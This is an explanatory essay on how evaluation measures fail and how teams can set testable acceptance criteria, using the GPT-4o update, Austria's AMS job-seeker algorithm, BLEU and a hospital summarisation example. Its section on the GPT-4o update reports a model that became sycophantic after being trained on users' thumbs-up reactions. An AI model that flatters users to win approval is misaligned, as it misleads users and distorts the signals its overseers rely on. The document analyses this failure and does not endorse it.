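This result is fairly benign, since a bigger search still finds a better system. But a bigger search can find a worse one if a few versions have very large errors in their scores. Suppose one version in a thousand has a flaw that adds 10 points to its score and nothing to its quality. A developer who tries 100 versions will probably not encounter one. Among 1,000 versions, there is a 63% chance of at least one, and it will almost certainly have the highest score and be chosen. The average quality of the chosen system is therefore about 1.6 when the developer tries 100 versions, but only about 1.0 with 1,000.

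Both are cases of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target.

Testing the winner on new cases corrects only some of this error. A version that scored 3 partly because the test happened to contain questions that suited it will score lower on a new test, but one that scored 3 because the measure rewards flattery will score about 3 again. To detect the effect of flattery, the developer needs a second measure whose errors have a different cause.

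### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions both to train the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025 and to evaluate it in the A/B test that favoured it. Testing the update on more users would therefore only have measured the same preference more precisely. OpenAI also suspected that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

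The expert testers who felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off provided a different source of evidence, an overall impression formed by talking to the model at length. Suppose this impression is as noisy as the score in the equal-variance example, but its errors are independent of the score's. The expected quality is then a third of the sum of the score and the impression. With a score of 3 alone, the expected quality is 1.5, but an impression of −1.5 lowers it to 0.5. Even a vague objection can therefore deserve considerable weight if it comes from outside the process that selected the model.

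OpenAI launched the update anyway and later called that the wrong decision. It then changed its launch process so that behaviour problems, such as deception or unreliability, could block a release even if the company had no exact measurement of them and the A/B test looked good. OpenAI also said it would test for sycophancy before launches, give more weight to hands-on checks and let volunteers try some models early. Someone still has to decide how strong a doubt must be to block a release, because testers can be wrong and stopping for every objection would hold back good models.

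### When accuracy becomes the definition of success

In the GPT-4o case, the company could reverse its decision within days. A measure is harder to abandon once it is in a requirements document, because the customer, the supplier and the public may all treat reaching the threshold as success. Hauer and colleagues recommend that outsiders ask separately whether the system reached the required threshold and whether that threshold was adequate for the intended use.

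According to *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025), the AMS expected its system to direct support to the people who would gain most from it and to reduce the time advisers needed to assess each person accurately. The responsible ministry's leaflet, *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem* (BMASGK, 2019), also presents the model as a way to improve the AMS's support, and promises an outside evaluation of its introduction.

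The technical work had a narrower aim. One goal was to assign people's job chances as accurately as possible, according to official answers published by epicenter.works, a digital-rights group. The company that built the system reported precision as evidence of its quality. Of the people the model placed in group A, 80% to 84% belonged there according to the label, compared with 81% to 91% for group C. The company gave no figure for group B and reported results for only nine selected sets of job seekers, although the system consisted of 96 models covering different labels, kinds of job seeker and stages of unemployment.

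A developer can reach the same precision with models that differ in overall accuracy, as a figure in Allhutter and colleagues' paper shows. Suppose 30 of 100 people belong in group A. One model places 30 people there and is right about 24. Another places only 10 there and is right about 8. Both have a precision of 80%, but the first classifies 88 of the 100 people correctly and the second 76. In their first paper, the developers said they had chosen the cut-offs by maximising the sum of sensitivity and specificity. The AMS later said it had set them so that errors would tend to fall in group B, where people would still get support. That choice was defensible and favoured the job seekers, but it means the precision figures partly depend on a decision about where errors should fall.

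People nevertheless came to answer doubts about the system with these figures. When the Ombudsman Board discussed the missing social skills, it noted in its report that individual predictions were right 80% to 85% of the time. An OECD comparison of employment services lists an accuracy figure for Austria, but Allhutter and colleagues suspect that this figure is actually the precision.

The service justified giving groups A and C less support by saying that, in its experience, expensive programmes did little to improve their chances. Precision does not measure whether that is true, and better support could make the system look worse. Suppose 15 of 100 people in group C find lasting work, so the predictions are 85% precise. If a new programme helps another 20 find lasting work, precision falls to 65%. The Ombudsman Board made the related point that if the predictions of poor prospects were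 correct, the service's support had evidently not improved those people's chances.

Achterhold and colleagues later tested a reconstruction of the model for young adults, using data on 678 people under 25 who had registered as job seekers in Vienna in 2014. They set aside 30% of these people for the test, and the model predicted about 67% of their outcomes correctly. The reported error rates imply that about a third of the young people found work as the label defines it, so predicting that no one would find work would have been right about as often. Half of the people the model placed in group A found work, compared with 73% in the official documentation. That figure of half is based on only about 20 people, but the researchers got similar results when they applied the model to all 678.

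The model also did badly at the service's own aim of saving money. Of the young people who found work, it placed only 15% in group A, and the other 85% would have stayed in the group that gets the most support. These results come from one age group in one city, and the researchers had to use a published simplification of the AMS's actual procedure. They are still a better guide to the system's usefulness than precision alone.

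### The criticism, the reply and the court case

Public criticism centred on discrimination. The published example model subtracted 0.14 from the score for being a woman and counted caring duties only for women. Allhutter and colleagues feared a feedback loop. People from disadvantaged groups would land in group C more often, get less support and stay unemployed for longer, which would lower the scores of similar people when the service updated the model.

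The AMS replied that the model captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. This is a reasonable argument about prediction, because if employers do discriminate, a model that ignored gender would overestimate women's chances. Whether including gender harms women depends on what a low score leads to. Giving the most help to people with the lowest scores would direct it to victims of discrimination, but the AMS planned to give these people, group C, less. In the Vienna test, however, the model overstated young women's chances relative to young men's. Young women were 19 percentage points more likely than young men to be placed in group A, although they were only 9 points more likely to find work. The model would therefore have wrongly denied support to women more often than to men.

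The service's other main reply was that advisers would make the final decision and treat the model as a second opinion. It added that the advisers' own estimates had tended to be more pessimistic than the model's. But advisers cannot tell which predictions are wrong, and they have to spend time explaining why whenever they overrule the model. Allhutter and colleagues report that advisers in Poland hardly ever changed the groups that a similar system suggested.

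Austria's data protection authority stopped the system in August 2020, before its planned nationwide launch at the start of 2021. After two rounds in court, the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS on September 1, 2025. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the court accepted that advisers kept full authority to decide, so the system was not prohibited automated decision-making. The court did not decide whether the measure behind the system was a good one.

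The system no longer exists, although Eurofound, an EU agency, writes that the decision supports its continued use. The authority's order forced the AMS to delete everything connected with the system in autumn 2020, including development work that the service values at about €2.5 million. The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* quotes the head of the AMS, Johannes Kopf, as saying that the service will not revive it. He considers the ruling a vindication and blames public prejudgement and hostility to technology for damaging the debate.

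### Outcomes that nobody sees

Using a system can also make some of its errors impossible to observe. Suppose a court uses a risk score to detain 300 of 1,000 defendants until trial. Of these 300, 180 would have reoffended if released and 120 would not. Of the 700 people the court releases, 140 reoffend. The court can count those 140 mistakes, and newspapers may report the worst of them. Nobody can identify the 120 people detained needlessly, because nobody can observe what they would have done if released.

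Every visible mistake is then an argument for a stricter threshold. If the court detains another 100 people, fewer of those it releases will reoffend, so its record will seem to improve, but the record won't include the additional needless detentions. The next version of the tool will also have less data to learn from, since it will have no outcomes for people like those in jail. Banks have the same problem with applicants they turn down for loans.

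The AMS could have seen everyone's later employment, but not what would have happened under a different decision. If someone in group C gets little support and stays unemployed, the prediction counts as correct, even if a course would have led to a job. The prediction may even have contributed to the person's unemployment. Achterhold and colleagues could not fully avoid this problem in their own test, because advisers may have given some of the young people support during the study period.

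One remedy is to make some decisions at random. When a company uses a model to screen ideas for new features, Chou and colleagues recommend trying out a random sample of the rejected ideas, provided they are suitable for testing on real users. An employment service could similarly offer full support to a random sample of group C and compare them with the rest of the group.

In the court example, releasing a random 30 of the 300 detainees would show that about 12 of them did not need to be detained. The other 18 or so would reoffend, which few courts would accept. Where a court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, researchers can instead compare strict judges with lenient ones. They can look at the defendants whom only the lenient judges release to get some idea of what the strict judges' detainees would have done, but they learn nothing about people whom every judge would detain.

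### Why translation researchers kept BLEU

A measure can also stay in use after the evidence for it has weakened if a research field depends on it. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie et al., 2021) examined 769 machine translation papers from 2010 to 2020 and found that 98.8% used BLEU and 74.3% used no other automatic metric. During those years, researchers proposed at least 108 metrics that they claimed were better. Papers increasingly relied on BLEU alone, and fewer supported their scores with human ratings or statistical significance tests.

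Each researcher had a sensible reason to keep using BLEU. A paper has to show an improvement on earlier systems, and the earlier papers reported BLEU scores. Switching to another metric would have meant obtaining the old systems' translations and scoring them again, and a reviewer might still have asked for BLEU. The whole field would have gained from switching, but the first researchers to switch would have taken on most of the extra work and risk.

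The scores were also less comparable than they looked. Marie and colleagues found that researchers often copied scores from earlier papers without checking that both papers had used the same data and calculated the metric the same way. BLEU depends on how a program splits text into words, so two laboratories can give the same translation different scores.

Replacing BLEU with a learned metric did not always improve the ranking of systems. In the 2025 WMT tests, the learned metric COMET22 ranked whole systems less accurately than BLEU, and it only drew level when the researchers tried to correct for systems tuned to such metrics. A new metric may therefore lose some of its advantage once developers start selecting systems by it, and an old one may recover a little once they stop optimising for it.

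Researchers knew about BLEU's weaknesses. Dhar and colleagues reviewed 257 papers on evaluation from 1981 to 2024 and found recurring concerns, including the habitual use of metrics with known weaknesses. Problems with metrics were discussed in 47% of the 192 papers from the main language-processing archive, but in only 18% of the 65 from the wider field of machine learning. The review also found that many of the concerns in this literature are missing from the checklists that institutions give researchers. A newcomer could therefore follow the official checklist and never come across the published criticism.

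### The case for fixing a measure early

Developers should not be free to change their measure whenever they like, because a team that picks its measure after seeing the results can pick the one that makes its system look best, perhaps without realising it. The same bias arises when a team picks the best-scoring of many versions. Suppose a system of exactly average quality, defined as zero, is scored on five measures with independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the five scores will be about 1.2 on average.

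Real measures of the same output usually have related errors, which makes the effect smaller. But developers can also choose the test cases, the threshold and which groups to report, as the nine sets of job seekers in the Austrian documentation show. The review by Dhar and colleagues includes a similar concern that the usual standards of statistical significance are too lenient when researchers have so much freedom. The European AI Act protects against this by requiring metrics defined in advance.

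A fixed measure also protects people inside an organisation. A safety team that agreed a threshold with management before a test is in a stronger position if the system misses that threshold a week before launch.

Specialists disagree about how much to fix in advance. Chou and colleagues, who include data scientists from large technology companies and universities, agreed that organisations should record what each experiment was meant to show. Some wanted to require a written hypothesis and a diagram of the expected causes and effects before every test. Others replied that busy colleagues would fill in the forms carelessly, and that the answers would look more precise than they were. One compromise is to ask only for the planned change and the main metrics, and to offer something useful in return, such as an automatic calculation of how many users the test needs.

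### Changing a measure without losing the record

A team can commit to a measure for one decision and still be able to find out later that the measure was wrong. The simplest way is to store raw outputs and outcomes as well as scores. For example, an employment service that records the start and end dates of every job, rather than only "success" or "failure", can change its definition of success from a job lasting 90 days to one lasting 120 and recalculate all its past results.

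Because the AMS data had been deleted, Achterhold and colleagues had to rebuild a simplified model from published figures and apply it to a survey designed for another purpose. Data protection law may limit how long an organisation can keep personal records. Stored records also can't supply information that nobody recorded, such as the hiring habits of Austrian employers.

Chou and colleagues would also store the circumstances of each test, including the model version and the kinds of users involved. They would include ideas that a team abandoned or that gave no clear result. Without these, the archive would contain mostly successes and a few memorable failures, and teams might keep repeating tests that had already produced nothing useful.

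Developers can also keep one measure out of training and selection and use it only to check the final version. Its errors should have different causes from the main measure's errors. For a chatbot trained on users' reactions, a review by experts who look for flattery would be a better check than a second survey of users. If the chosen version fails and the team keeps submitting others until one passes, the withheld measure becomes another basis for selection and a less independent check.

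Organisers of public leaderboards can slow this process with the Ladder algorithm, one of the remedies in Dhar and colleagues' review. It reports a contestant's new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so contestants learn little from small changes in score that may be due entirely to chance.

When a team changes its criteria, it can give each version a number and a date, and state the version with every score. Without version numbers, a reader who saw SWE-2's score on FrontierCode fall by half might think the model had become worse. Applying the old and new criteria to the same outputs for a while helps show how much of a change in the score comes from the criteria. Translation researchers could have moved away from BLEU more easily if they had routinely published their systems' translations along with the scores.

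If the system changes at the same time as the criteria, the team also needs answers from the old and new systems to the same inputs. Chou and colleagues describe shadow evaluation, in which a company runs a new model on live requests alongside the current one but shows users only the current model's answers. Evaluators can then compare the two models' answers to each request under both sets of criteria. The method suits single answers better than long conversations because users can't reply to the new model.

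A team can set the date of the next review when it adopts the measure. If it reconsiders the measure only after disappointing results, its revisions will tend to favour the system. Hauer and colleagues suggest that operators disclose how often they evaluate a system in use and what happens if the results are unsatisfactory. Chou and colleagues say that a team should be able to retire measures as well as add them during a review, since a long list of scores becomes hard to interpret.

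Such a review must do more than update the model. The AMS planned to recalculate its model with new data, but that would not have shown whether 90 days of work in seven months was the right definition of success. A useful review would have started with the people in group C who had been randomly chosen to receive full support. If many more of them had found lasting work than the rest of the group, the service would have had good reason to drop the rule, however precise the model's predictions had been.

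## Turning stakeholder expectations into testable criteria

Austria's Ombudsman Board complained that nobody had explained why 90 days of work within seven months should count as success. A team can avoid such unexplained rules by asking the people who will use a system, or be affected by its decisions, what they expect of it, and by recording how each expectation became a criterion. But people rarely state their expectations in a testable form. For example, a doctor's requirement that a tool "must not miss anything dangerous" is easy to agree with but too vague for a tester to check.

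Hauer, Adler and Zweig (2021), in *Assuring Fairness of Algorithmic Decision Making*, propose a method for turning stakeholders' expectations into tests of whether a decision system is fair. It builds on acceptance test-driven development, a software engineering practice in which customers, developers and testers agree on examples of how a system should behave and turn them into tests before anyone writes the code. Hauer and colleagues think the method could also suit other ethical requirements that have no clear definition, but say that only industrial trials can show whether it does. To follow the method step by step, suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarise patients' records for its emergency doctors.

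### Collecting examples

The traditional group is a customer or business expert, a developer and a tester. Hauer and colleagues add lawyers, data scientists, ethicists and members of groups that might face discrimination, so that the examples reflect as many perspectives as possible. The hospital invites an emergency doctor, a nurse, a pharmacist, a patient with severe allergies, a lawyer, a developer and a tester.

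The group begins with examples rather than a definition of "dangerous". Each person describes situations they have seen or fear, and says what a good summary would do. A fixed format helps people who join later understand the examples. Hauer mentions Gherkin, a simple description language built on the words "given", "when" and "then". In the hospital's examples, the "when" is always the moment the tool writes a summary, so the table leaves it out.

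| Given a record in which… | then the summary should… | Raised by |
|---|---|---|
| the allergy list contains penicillin | name the penicillin allergy | Pharmacist |
| the allergy list is empty, but an old letter describes a swollen throat after penicillin | report the reaction and say where it comes from | Patient |
| a later test ruled out an allergy | not present it as a current allergy | Pharmacist |
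| the patient takes a blood thinner | name the drug and the dose | Doctor |
| the laboratory has not yet reported this morning's blood test | say that the result is pending | Nurse |
| an earlier note calls the patient "difficult" | leave the remark out unless it affects treatment | Patient |

The second example is the most useful because it exposes the developer's mistaken assumption that an allergy is always an entry in the allergy list. The patient knows that hers appears only in a letter, and that this is when a doctor most needs the tool. The third example prevents the tool from passing the first two simply by listing every drug that appears near the word "allergy".

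### From examples to a criterion

The group then sorts the examples and looks for a rule that covers each cluster. The first three all concern allergies, and the group sums them up in a draft:

*Fewer than 1% of summaries omit a recorded allergy.*

This is already much better than "it must not miss anything dangerous", because two testers could apply it and mostly agree. But the wording still lets a bad tool pass. Suppose 20% of patients have a recorded allergy and the tool omits it from 4% of their summaries. Only 0.8% of all summaries then omit an allergy, because the other patients had none to omit. The criterion should therefore count only patients who have an allergy. It also has to say whether a letter counts as a record, and whether naming four of a patient's five allergies is good enough. A second draft settles these points:

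*Among patients with an allergy anywhere in their record, fewer than 1% of summaries omit any current allergy.*

A tool could meet this criterion by copying out the entire record, so the group also needs criteria that limit the length of a summary and the number of invented facts. It needs others for blood thinners, pending results and whatever else the doctors consider dangerous to omit. With five such criteria, each with a limit of 1%, up to 5% of summaries could have a dangerous omission even if the tool meets them all. The group may therefore want a separate limit on the total share of summaries with a dangerous omission.

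The 1% threshold needs a justification. Hauer notes that stakeholders can hardly be expected to name thresholds themselves, and recommends that they work out concrete test cases with technical experts. Converting the percentage into a number of cases can help. If the department writes 20,000 summaries a year for patients with allergies, 1% means up to 200 omissions a year. The doctor can then say what would happen in those cases. Prescribing software that checks allergies separately would catch some of the omissions, but it wouldn't help when a doctor gives an injection before opening the software. The hospital can also check how often its doctors' own summaries omit an allergy. A tool with a 1% omission rate would be better than doctors with a 3% rate, but worse than doctors with a 0.2% rate.

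An overall threshold can hide a group of patients for whom the tool works badly. Suppose 10% of patients have mostly scanned paper records, and the tool omits an allergy for 6% of them and 0.3% of everyone else. The overall rate is 0.87%, so the tool passes. Hauer and colleagues discuss the same problem with minorities in fairness tests and suggest that a team may need two thresholds, one for a sample that reflects the real population and one for a sample with equal numbers from each group. When the quality is fairness, the people setting the criteria must also check that they are compatible, since several fairness measures cannot all hold at once.

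### Writing the tests

In acceptance test-driven development, the team writes the tests first and expects all of them to fail, because the system doesn't exist yet. This order matters more for a learned system than for ordinary software. Hauer warns that developers who gather the training data first can overlook a scenario there and then again in the tests. Tests based on the group's examples don't depend on the training data or the learning method, so the hospital can rerun them whenever the supplier updates the model.

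Some tests need constructed inputs. For a hiring system, Hauer and colleagues suggest swapping the gender in real applications and checking whether the decision changes. The hospital could similarly add a penicillin allergy to records that have none, creating as many cases as it wants with a known right answer. But planted allergies may be easier to find than real ones, so the hospital should also use real records that a pharmacist has read in full.

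The check can also be wrong. A program that searches each summary for the word "penicillin" would wrongly fail one that says "allergic to amoxicillin and related antibiotics" and wrongly pass one that says "no penicillin allergy". If the hospital's model judge or tired human reader catches only 90% of omissions, a test that supports a 1% limit on detected omissions supports only a looser limit of about 1.1% on all omissions.

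### How many cases a threshold needs

Suppose the tool summarises the records of n different patients with allergies and omits nothing. If its true omission rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, the hospital rules out any rate that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate it cannot rule out satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

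For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This "rule of three" gives 300 cases for a limit of 1% (the exact number is 299), which is why the pharmacy in the earlier example needed 300 dangerous answers. A limit of 0.1% would require 3,000 cases, more than a pharmacist could read in full in a reasonable time.

If the tool omits one allergy in 300 cases, its measured rate is 0.33%, well below the threshold. But the hospital can no longer be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, only that it is below about 1.6%. The criterion doesn't yet specify whether the 1% limit applies to the measured rate or the true rate, so it doesn't settle whether the tool passes. If the measured rate has to be below 1%, the tool passes with one omission or even two, and a tool with a true rate of 1.5% would pass about 17% of the time. If the hospital has to be 95% confident that the true rate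 is below 1%, the tool fails with a single omission in 300 cases.

Under the stricter reading, good tools would often fail. The table shows how many cases the hospital needs if it decides in advance to tolerate some omissions, and how often a tool would pass if its true omission rate were 0.5%, half the permitted rate.

| Omissions allowed | Cases needed | Chance that a tool with a 0.5% rate passes |
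|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% |
| 10 | about 1,700 | 76% |

A tool twice as good as required would fail the smallest test more than three times out of four. A hospital that can test only 300 cases should know this before it rejects a supplier.

If the team finds one omission in 300 cases, adding 173 more and passing the tool if they contain no omissions gives it a second chance to pass, even though the table allows one omission in 473. Under this procedure, a tool with a true omission rate of exactly 1% would pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. If the developers fix the fault first, they need new cases, since the old ones are no longer an independent check.

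### How often a criterion has to hold

Two tools can both omit allergies from 1% of summaries but fail in different ways. The first omits them at random, so a second summary of the same record would probably include the missing allergy. If doctors request ten summaries of a patient's record during a stay, the chance that at least one omits an allergy is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. The second tool always omits the allergies of the same 1% of patients, perhaps because it cannot read a certain kind of scanned letter, and never omits anyone else's. A test that summarises each record only once cannot tell the two tools apart.

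Language models can be much less consistent than their average scores suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the models answered them repeatedly. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Given several chances, each of the five could solve every family at least once, so the failures came mostly from inconsistency rather than a lack of ability.

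Arithmetic explains part of a drop like this, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The figures don't predict how often these models fail at ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. Even so, the figures show why a buyer should ask whether "97% correct" refers to one attempt or to every attempt.

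The hospital can therefore add the number of attempts to its criterion:

*For more than 99% of patients with an allergy anywhere in their record, five separate summaries all include every current allergy.*

To test this with no failures allowed, the hospital still needs only 300 patients, but it needs five summaries of each patient's record, or 1,500 in total. It should not count these as 1,500 independent cases, because five summaries of one record are likely to share the same faults. The hospital could also shuffle the order of the documents in each record, much as questions vary on the exam.

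### Expectations that no measure captures

The group still has no test for the patient's example about the word "difficult". The developer could ban the word, but a summary that says the patient "again insisted on seeing a consultant" would give the same impression. The group tries several definitions, but none separates prejudice from useful information, such as a warning that a patient has attacked staff.

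Hauer and colleagues ask teams to document any situation that no measure can identify. The hospital might record the patient's example, the definitions the group rejected, and a plan for a nurse and a patient representative to read 50 summaries every three months. This record is weaker than a test, but without it, a developer who joined a year later would see only the automated tests and reasonably assume they covered everything people had asked for.

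A team can also start from goals, using Goal-Question-Metric, a method Victor Basili and David Weiss developed for software projects at NASA in the 1980s. The team sets a goal, breaks it into questions, and chooses metrics to answer them. The hospital's goal might be to judge whether the summaries are safe from an emergency doctor's point of view. The team could then ask how often summaries leave out facts that would change the treatment, and how often they contain invented facts. Each question needs at least one metric, and any metric that doesn't help answer a question is unnecessary.

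Starting from goals makes it easier to notice a missing area, such as invented facts. Nobody in the hospital's group gave an example of one, perhaps because human colleagues rarely invent allergies. But a team that works only from goals could easily choose "share of allergies included" as a measure and overlook the patient whose allergy appears only in a letter. The hospital could use Goal-Question-Metric to list the questions, then ask the group for examples under each one.

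### An assurance case for the hospital tool

Even after the tool passes all its tests, somebody has to decide whether it is safe enough to use, because the group may have missed a danger or tested on unusually tidy records. Hauer and colleagues therefore combine the tests with an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to evidence and states the assumptions connecting them. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) lists aerospace, railways, cars and health care among the fields that use assurance cases, and notes that various regulators encourage their use to support certification.

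According to *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), an assurance case consists of top-level claims, an argument that supports them, and the evidence on which the argument rests. The writer of the case breaks the main claim into smaller claims until a document or test result can support each one. Suppose the hospital's main claim is that the tool is safe enough to give emergency doctors a first overview of adult patients. As context, the case adds that doctors can open the full record from the summary.

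| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The criteria cover the main dangers | Minutes of the group's meetings; five years of incident reports | Past incidents resemble future ones |
| The tool meets the criteria | Test results for 300 patients, five summaries each | The test records resemble those of next year's patients |
| Doctors cope with the remaining errors | A trial in which doctors treat simulated patients using summaries with planted omissions | Doctors on a busy night behave as they did in the trial |
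| The hospital will notice if the tool gets worse | A monthly check of 100 summaries; a way for staff to report errors | Staff report the errors they find |

The table makes the gaps easier to see. The hospital has already run the tests in the second row, but may never have thought of the trial in the third. Without that trial, the argument depends on doctors opening the full record whenever a summary is wrong, but a doctor who trusts the summary has no reason to check. The fourth row is also weak. If omissions rose to 2%, a sample of 100 patients with allergies would contain no omissions about 13% of the time, and a sample of all patients would miss the change more often.

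The hospital can also use the assumptions to decide when to reopen the case. If it buys new record software, the test records may no longer resemble the current ones, in which case the second claim loses its support even though the test score is the same. Hauer and colleagues would include such conditions in the case as separate claims. In their fairness example, one claim is that nobody has published a new fairness measure that the team should consider. In its guidance *Annexe 5*, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, similarly expects the argument to cover monitoring and reassessment as well as the system's design.

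The hospital can leave part of the assurance case to the company that sells the tool. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* describes modular cases, in which a manufacturer builds on the cases of its suppliers. Here, the company could supply the argument about how the tool handles scanned letters, and the hospital could write the argument about its own doctors and patients.

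The choice of main claim affects what an assurance case can show. In the running example of Hauer and colleagues, a hiring system has to be fair enough to minimise the risk of lawsuits. A company can act on that goal, but an applicant who is treated unfairly and cannot afford a lawyer adds little to the risk. An assurance case could therefore support this claim and still provide little evidence about whether the system treats applicants fairly.

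### What trials of the method have found

The main industrial trial, published in 2023, concerned software that assigns doctors in training to hospitals and departments. Hauer took part as facilitator, together with the software company rotable and two consultancies. The team first interviewed students, doctors and hospital administrators about what would make a schedule fair. They wanted the following:

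- a say in where students go
- stable placements
- similar waiting times for everyone
- early notice of future placements
- no discrimination
- an explanation of how the schedules come about
- access to statistics that show whether the schedules meet these requirements

Most published fairness measures concern discrimination, so a team that had started from those measures would probably have missed most of the list.

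The finished assurance case had about 70 smaller claims and called for about 80 pieces of evidence, about 30 of them distinct. Half of the evidence was not yet available because the software lacked the necessary functions, such as a way for students to comment on their schedules. The company had not originally planned to provide about a quarter of it. The assurance case was therefore less useful as proof that the software was fair than as a list of things to build, and Hauer considers it quite valuable for that second purpose.

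This is encouraging but limited evidence. The people who ran the trial also judged it, the details are confidential, and Hauer doesn't report whether the schedules became fairer. The trial tested only the assurance case. Hauer writes in his 2024 thesis that, to his knowledge, nobody had yet combined it with acceptance test-driven development in practice. He also finds little scientific literature on that method itself. It is hard to establish whether the method is worth the extra effort, because no company builds the same product twice to compare.

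This process takes considerable effort. The core team in the trial met every three weeks, and rotable planned to revise the case every three months until it could provide all the evidence. Hauer recommends sessions of two to four people, with a facilitator who is not one of the system's developers. In *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*, Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues (2024) also describe adapting a general pattern to a particular system as costly and slow. They say a case becomes especially hard to maintain when requirements change or a claim stops being true, which is common in systems with learned components.

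Reisinger and Wazir (2024), in *Integrating Fairness in AI Development*, report on work with three development teams in one Austrian research project. They recommend appointing a "challenger", with or without technical knowledge, to point out whatever is unclear and could lead to unfairness. They found that some companies struggled to build the knowledge of data and testing that the method requires. All the partners were small companies, start-ups or cultural organisations, so the project does not show how the method works in a large company or hospital.

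A more serious danger is that a well-organised argument can make weak evidence look strong. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people working on the safety case had missed serious dangers, largely because they assumed that an aircraft with some 30 years of service was safe anyway and treated the case as paperwork to confirm this.

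The hospital could make the same mistake. If each of the four claims in its table independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only 66%, even though the table looks convincing. A reviewer should therefore try to show that the main claim is false, for example by looking for patients whom the tool would harm. *LLMs as Judges* explores whether language models could review assurance cases automatically. A model could probably detect a claim without evidence, but it couldn't determine from the document alone whether the patients in the test records resembled the hospital's own.

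### How product teams do this now

Few teams that build products on language models work this systematically. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025, in organisations ranging from start-ups to Fortune 500 companies. Twelve began with "vibe checks", trying out the system and relying on their impressions. Fourteen described turning vague qualities into more specific ones. For example, one person who worked on AI-written stories for schools listed what he liked and disliked in the outputs, and later used the list as criteria. This is similar to collecting examples from a group, but it relied on one person's judgement.

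Agreeing on a criterion was often harder than calculating a score. One participant called a meeting to ask colleagues what they meant by quality and found that they all meant different things. They settled on "groundedness", meaning that the customer's documents support the answer, because people objected to it least. The participant then asked what the team would do if the score were 0.5, and whether it would withdraw the product if scores were bad, but nobody would answer.

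van der Maden and colleagues call this problem the results-actionability gap. Teams collect evaluation data but cannot turn them into improvements, and 17 of the 19 participants described some form of it. The gap seems to combine two problems. In the groundedness example, the team had a measure but no threshold and no agreed consequence. An acceptance criterion would supply the threshold, and the team could decide the consequence at the same meeting. Reisinger and Wazir recommend asking at the start what a team will do if the system misses a fairness threshold.

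An acceptance criterion doesn't solve the other problem, which is finding the cause of a bad score. If the hospital's tool omits three allergies in 300 cases, the search step may have missed the letters, or the model may have read them and left the allergies out. The hospital can tell which happened only if it stores the text that the search step passed to the model. One participant began with a list of events that must not happen, derived requirements from it, and linked every test to a requirement. A failed test then showed which requirement the product had missed, though not always why.

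The study recommends planning the evaluation alongside the product, asking experts to explain why an output is wrong, and changing one thing at a time. Measuring the effect of a single change requires large tests. If omissions fall from three in 300 to one in another 300 after a prompt change, a result at least that favourable would occur about 31% of the time even if the new prompt made no difference. Changing one thing at a time can also miss improvements that require two changes together.

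van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal judgement is a necessary adaptation to language models rather than a failure of method. It is certainly a good way to discover what to test, as the expert testers of the GPT-4o update showed. But the interviews record what practitioners say they do and do not show that products judged informally turn out well. One participant, who worked on a system for medical speech, said that "one word wrong can negate the rest of the entire clinical report". An overall impression is a poor way to estimate how often that happens.

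### What the AI Act requires providers to document

Some of the practitioners evaluated their products partly to comply with the European AI Act. Before a provider puts a high-risk system on the market, Article 11 requires technical documentation, and Annex IV lists its contents. The provider must describe:

- the metrics it used to measure accuracy, robustness, compliance with the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, and potentially discriminatory effects
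- the test procedures and the main characteristics of the test data, with dated and signed test reports
- the expected overall accuracy for the system's purpose, and the accuracy for specific groups of people on whom it is meant to be used
- why the performance metrics are appropriate for this particular system

Article 15 also requires the provider to state the accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use, where the hospital can read them. The provider must keep the technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years after putting the system on the market.

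The last item on the list comes closest to addressing the concerns of Hauer and colleagues, because a provider cannot satisfy it by reporting a high score. Minutes showing why the group chose allergies, counted letters and accepted 1% would be a good start. But the Act doesn't require an assurance case, and a provider could write its explanation without consulting any doctors or patients.

These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under European safety law. The later date would probably apply to the hospital's tool if it counts as a medical device, which depends largely on whether its maker intends doctors to base treatment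 on the summaries.

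## Revising criteria and handling disagreement among stakeholders

The hospital's group wrote its criteria before anyone had read a summary. Once its members start grading summaries, they will probably want to change some criteria. They may notice a fault that nobody had imagined, or find that a rule they all accepted gives an absurd result. They may also disagree about what makes a summary good, and better wording will settle only some of those disagreements.

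### How grading changes the criteria

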